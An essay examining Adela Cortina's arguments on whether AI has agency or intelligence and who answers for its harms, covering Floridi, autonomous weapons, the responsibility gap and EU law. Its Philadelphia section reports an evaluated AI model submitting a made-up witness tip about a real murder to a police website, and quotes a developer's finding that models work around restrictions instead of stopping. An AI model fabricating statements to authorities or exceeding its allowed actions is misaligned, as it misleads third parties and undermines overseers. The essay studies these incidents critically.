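Cortina accepts that machines act. She takes from Floridi the idea that AI is a form of agency without intelligence. Floridi (2026), in *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This Is Not Intelligence"), expects people to use the term "AI" one day as they now use "horsepower", without taking it literally. He explained the idea to Public Seminar by describing a jigsaw puzzle of a million pieces on a transparent screen. A person on one side sees Raphael's *School of Athens* taking shape and assumes that whoever is assembling it understands the picture. The AI system on the other side has only blank white pieces and matches them by shape.

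Cortina defines agency as an entity's capacity to act by itself, which inert things lack. People program the machine at first, but it then runs without their intervention and can modify its program as it learns. It is not a moral agent, because it has no conscience or moral sense. Cortina can therefore accept nearly everything engineers say about what their systems do, which makes her position more moderate than it sounds.

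The phrase "agency without intelligence" also exposes Cortina to her own complaint about words. She fears that people will forget the qualification in "functional autonomy", and if they do, they can just as easily forget the one in "agency without intelligence". Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that AI researchers often call a system an agent without presupposing subjectivity or any robust moral responsibility, while philosophers usually expect more of an agent.

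Floridi himself once went further than she does. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They used three criteria for an agent:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

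Floridi and Sanders count an agent as morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any action violates it, a view they call "mind-less morality". A hospital pump, for example, might read a patient's condition, adjust the dose of a drug unprompted and learn better rules for doing so. If the threshold is the maximum safe dose, the pump is good as long as it stays below it. It would be accountable, because people can judge its actions as good or evil, but not responsible, because it cannot deserve blame.

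Cortina wants to use "external independence" for what they call autonomy, so part of the disagreement is about words. Their vocabulary lets the hospital judge the pump without first settling whether it has a mind. But the hospital could do this equally well by calling the pump dangerous and withdrawing it. Calling it evil adds little, and may distract people from asking who set the maximum dose.

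The philosopher Carissa Véliz rejects even the weaker kind of agency. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she argues that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they lack sentience. Cortina relies on conscience instead, so a discovery that some machine can feel would weaken her argument less than Véliz's.

### From special intelligence to none

Cortina has not always denied that machines are intelligent. In 2019 she defined intelligence broadly, as the capacity to pursue goals, plan, foresee the consequences of actions and use tools. She spoke of "intelligences" in the plural and included those of animals and plants. She said that machines had "special intelligence" and that only general intelligence needed a body. In February 2025 she still used the plural and granted machines a special intelligence.

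A year later she called the term "artificial intelligence" unfortunate. "It is artificial, but it is not intelligence", Cortina said, because intelligence would require a biological body through which to be in the world, understand it from a cultural background and take a stand towards it. She was also disagreeing with the writer Kate Crawford, who holds that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent because it consists of natural resources, fuel and human labour. By October 2026, according to *Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad*, she regarded intelligence as exclusive to human beings. That would exclude machines as well as the animals and plants she discussed in her 2019 lecture.

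By late 2026, a single leading model can write and test software, work through a mathematical proof, discuss a medical case, draft a speech and carry out long, multi-step tasks. Under Cortina's 2019 definition, such a model has more intelligence than the systems she called intelligent then. Her new definition excludes every machine without a biological body, however well it performs.

She may have good grounds for this change. A definition that covers plants is very wide, and Floridi's distinction between acting successfully and understanding is useful. But the change is also convenient, because if machines have no intelligence of any kind, a concession she made in 2022 can never apply to them. She had conceded that a machine with general intelligence like ours would be autonomous and a person. The breadth of current models isn't enough to meet that condition, because for her general intelligence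 includes the common sense that comes from living in a body. But she can no longer use the easiest argument that the condition is unmet, which was that each machine could do only one kind of thing.

Better results don't refute her premises about conscience and intention, because she never inferred the lack of a conscience from machines' poor results. A model can solve harder problems, or problems in more fields, without showing that it can feel guilt or mean an apology.

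### Which ends are worth pursuing?

In Cartagena, Cortina said that AI cannot define which ends are worth pursuing because it is not intelligent. If she meant that it cannot propose ends and argue for them, she was wrong. A user can ask a current model which diseases a small research fund should study first, and it will rank them, give reasons for the ranking and revise it in response to objections. The ranking may be bad, but human committees also produce bad rankings.

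In her February lecture, Cortina says that intelligence consists less in solving problems, as an engineer does, than in deciding which problems are worth solving. But if choosing ends is part of what "intelligent" means, then saying that AI cannot choose them because it is not intelligent explains nothing. The obstacle she has in mind seems to be that the model wants nothing and will not live with the result. That is a claim about its will and interests, which even a very clever system might lack.

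Her discourse ethics gives her a better argument, which doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is. It bases norms on what everyone affected could accept, so being intelligent doesn't give anyone the right to set ends for other people. A town choosing between a new bridge and a new school might hire a consultant from abroad who understands the costs better than anyone on the council, but the choice would still belong to the people who will use the bridge or the school. The same is true if the town consults a language model instead.

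## Who is responsible when an AI system does harm?

A town that consults a language model is still responsible for what it builds. Cortina said in 2025 that the usual practice of calling robots autonomous has a "perverse consequence", because it moves responsibility away from the people behind what the robots do. In 2026, Cortina described a "real temptation" to leave decisions to algorithms and so avoid responsibility. She said that algorithms offer solutions but do not make decisions, because they have no conscience or will, so human beings have to decide.

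Cortina's claim is not always true as a description. If a bank's software turns down loan applications automatically, nobody at the bank decides on any particular application, though people there did decide to install the software and where to set the threshold. Her claim works better as a demand that someone answer for the refusals and for the choice to automate them.

### The charge of ideology

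Cortina connects this evasion with money and power. In her 2026 lecture, she said that people who promise general AI without enough scientific basis, and who want economic and political power, have created an ideology. Technology companies compete for attention, so they keep the public interested by announcing astonishing innovations. A machine that supposedly thinks for itself attracts more attention than a product that someone owns and maintains. In a heading of her 2024 book, Cortina writes that the first ethical duty of the technosciences is not to deceive.

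*Inteligencia artificial en el debate público*, a study of Spanish digital media in the year after ChatGPT's launch, offers some support for her view. It concludes that presenting AI as an abstract and uncontrollable force weakens the perception of human responsibility for developing and regulating it. Because the study examines media discourse, it is better evidence of what people published than of what readers came to believe. Villarreal (2026), in *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, reported on Spanish experts who discussed the same kind of story, in which AI has autonomous powers and poses almost warlike threats.

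A company can profit from a true prediction, so its motive doesn't show that the prediction is false. The Spanish media study also found voices that played down the risks and tried to discredit people who warned of them, which could help a company avoid regulation just as well as exaggerating the risks.

### The electronic person

In May 2016, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee published a draft report on robots and civil law. It proposed giving at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", with specific rights and obligations, including that of repairing any damage they caused. The Parliament's resolution of February 2017 dropped the mention of rights but kept the idea as one option for the European Commission to study, alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

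More than 200 experts in AI, robotics, law, medicine and ethics signed an open letter, first published in April 2018, against the proposal to give robots legal status. They argued that the proposal overestimated what robots could do, under the influence of science fiction and a sensationalist press. They also argued that a status modelled on that of a natural person would give robots human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with European and international charters that protect only human beings. A status modelled on that of a company would require human beings behind the robot to direct it.

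The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself took a position close to Cortina's. It resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

Cortina is glad that the proposal failed but rejects the experts' argument from human rights. If robots were persons, she says, they would have to have those rights and the charters would have to change, so the rights cannot be an objection to recognising robots as persons. She notes that philosophers already discuss persons beyond our species. Martha Nussbaum counts sentient animals as persons in a broad sense, and David DeGrazia calls great apes and dolphins "borderline persons". For Cortina, the only good reason to deny robots this status is that they are not autonomous.

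Cortina is right that a charter written for human beings can't settle who else deserves protection. But the committee was trying to get victims paid, and a legal person, such as a limited company, need not be a moral one. According to a 2023 essay in Letras Libres, machines can't be morally responsible because they lack free will and consciousness, but the law could in principle make them legally responsible, as it does with companies.

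Cortina also has a practical objection to making robots "electronic persons". Robots own nothing, so any compensation would have to come from their owners or from insurance. An electronic person could pay only with money that people had set aside for it, and if the damage exceeded that, the new status might protect the owner from paying the rest. This objection is stronger than her complaint that the word "person" causes confusion.

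### A decision with reasons

Cortina proposes that a human being make the final decision and be able to give reasons for it. She also wants the people affected to be able to trace an algorithm back to its makers, their biases and their aims, which she calls traceability.

Sarah Wysocki, a Washington teacher, lost her job over an unexplained score. Cortina presents this as a case of people handing a judgment over to a machine, but people formally made the final decision to dismiss her. They did not give her a reason that she could check.

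Cathy O'Neil's book, Cortina's source, shows why that mattered. The model behind the score compared pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier scores and attributed the difference to the teacher. Wysocki had noticed that some of her new pupils arrived with good scores but could barely read. There were also signs that staff at other schools had corrected pupils' answers before handing in the tests. If that had happened to her pupils, their honest results a year later would look like a decline and lower her score.

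On this account, the fault lay in the data. Cortina says that designers introduce biases into systems, consciously or not, but a list of the designers and their biases would not have helped Wysocki much. She needed to know which earlier scores the model had used, and even that explanation would have been of little use without someone who had the power to correct the result. When she raised her suspicion, a district official found the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and the dismissal stood.

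### Weapons and landmines

Autonomous weapons can identify, select and attack targets without a human operator. Critics call them "killer robots" and say they violate human dignity, because they leave a machine to distinguish soldiers from civilians and may attack hospitals or camps indiscriminately. Cortina thinks this controversy loses its force once people realise that such weapons are no more autonomous than anti-personnel mines. They have no conscience, so investigators must trace an attack back to the people responsible. She would like people to stop using the term "autonomous weapons systems".

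The comparison with a landmine works well for blame. When a mine kills a farmer, people ask who laid it, who ordered it laid and who failed to clear the field, rather than blaming the mine itself.

It does much less to calm the controversy. Most critics object that no human being judges whether this particular person may be killed, and that is true even if the weapon is no more autonomous in Kant's sense than a mine. In one respect the newer weapon is worse than a mine. Mines stay where soldiers put them, so a minefield can be mapped, but a drone that searches a wide area and picks its targets with a learned model may strike people and places that its commander never considered.

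Mines are also an odd example for someone who wants to calm a debate. In 1997, governments agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, largely because a child can set one off as easily as a soldier can. If autonomous weapons are like mines, that is a reason to restrict them, so Cortina's comparison supports the critics' conclusion even though it corrects their vocabulary. She does not oppose restrictions, and points out that AI ethics codes require human supervision of decisions.

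### The responsibility gap

Cortina assumes that harm done by an AI system can always be traced back to a responsible person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias challenged this assumption in "The responsibility gap" (2004). He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator may be able to predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. It can then cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

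Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, the commanding officer did not choose this target, and punishing the weapon makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

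Neither argument depends on the machine being a moral agent. The gap arises because Cortina is right that the machine cannot bear the blame. Identifying everyone involved doesn't by itself close the gap, since it may turn out that none of them did anything wrong.

Daniel Tigard, in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had proposed that engineers and institutions prevent the responsibility gap by designing and organising a system so that at least one person in the chain understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. This asks for more than Cortina's traceability, which requires only that people can find out who was involved. Danaher, who disagrees with Cortina about robot minds, suggested in 2022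 that some gaps may be welcome because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. Cortina would surely see this as the temptation she warns against.

Cortina's best reply is that someone can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. If a dog that has never bitten anyone bites a visitor, the owner may have done nothing wrong, but the visitor can still expect the owner to explain what happened, pay the doctor and keep the dog on a lead. Companies can owe the same when their unpredictable machines do harm. They may also be to blame for releasing a system whose behaviour they knew they couldn't predict. This reply doesn't fully satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to bear the moral weight of a killing, which compensation doesn't achieve.

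Tracing responsibility can also lead to the wrong person. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her correctly as a pedestrian, and crash investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had not been watching the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. A rule that a human must always make the final decision can put someone in this position unless they also have the time, knowledge and power to intervene.

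Responsibility can also be spread across too many people. In *Automatización y autonomía moral*, Degli-Esposti (2026) assigns moral responsibility to AI developers and to users, whose interactions help improve the systems. Users can reasonably be held responsible for how they choose to use AI, but if millions of them share responsibility for a harm, the victim has nobody in particular to turn to.

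### The false tip in Philadelphia

Cortina's rule can be applied to a 2026 case involving a far more capable system than the one that rated Wysocki. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about a real unsolved murder, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". There was no such witness, and the website gave no description of the killer.

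Anthropic told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and gave it access to the live internet. Its instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but the company said they "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic was also responsible for monitoring the test, and it found the tip in its logs only on 28 September. The police first heard of it on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and that no investigator had received it.

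Neither part of Cortina's rule was followed that night. No human approved the message before it went out, and the police could not have known that a machine had written it. The message was easy to trace later, because one company had built the model, ordered the test and kept the records. But nobody noticed the record of this message for 72 days, so it was of no use until then.

Anthropic has to answer for the tip, and it largely has. It notified the police, published its own account and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Nobody at the company can be blamed for lying, since there is no sign that anyone there meant to deceive the police. But people who let a model make up its own tasks on random live websites could have foreseen that it would submit a form somewhere. They can fairly be blamed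 for leaving forms out of the instructions and for the slow detection, which the police called "unacceptable". Matthias's gap is therefore narrow here, because the risk was predictable even though the exact words weren't.

The case also tests Cortina's warning about language. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) makes Claude the subject of its sentences, as when Claude submits a sensitive form "when it should not have". The company attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. This vocabulary directs attention to the model's habits, and it fits the false tip poorly, since no instruction had restricted the use of forms. Still, it misled nobody about who was answerable. The police addressed their demand to "technology companies", and Fortune reported that critics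 were calling for more regulation. People can evidently talk about a machine as if it acted and still hold its maker responsible, at least when the maker is known and admits what happened.

The public accounts name the company but not the people who wrote the instructions or were supposed to read the logs. Cortina says that people are ultimately responsible, but in practice responsibility is often traced only as far as a company, which is a legal person without a conscience. Identifying the company may be enough for an apology or damages, but it doesn't show who made the decision or why.

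### What EU law requires

European law contains much of Cortina's rule, though in a weaker form and spread across several acts. In 2019, Cortina cited the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A company could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve all of the computer's proposals. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made that harder by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

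The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers use to evaluate or dismiss staff. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, resist the tendency to trust them too much, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties answer part of Elish's worry, but the Act does not generally meet Cortina's requirement that a human take each final decision. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

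The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. A European teacher in Wysocki's position could use this right if the statistical model that rated her legally counted as an AI system, which is uncertain. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as the weapons that Cortina compares with mines.

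Other laws govern compensation. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. When judging whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. For the harms it covers, the directive addresses much of Matthias's problem, because the manufacturer must pay even if no one is found to be at fault. Manufacturers may still have a defence if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

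The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. It would not compensate a teacher for losing her job over a bad score, or a police force for time wasted on a false tip. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped with some such claims by making it easier to prove that someone's fault led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with such claims must therefore rely mainly on national law, which often requires them to prove who was at fault.
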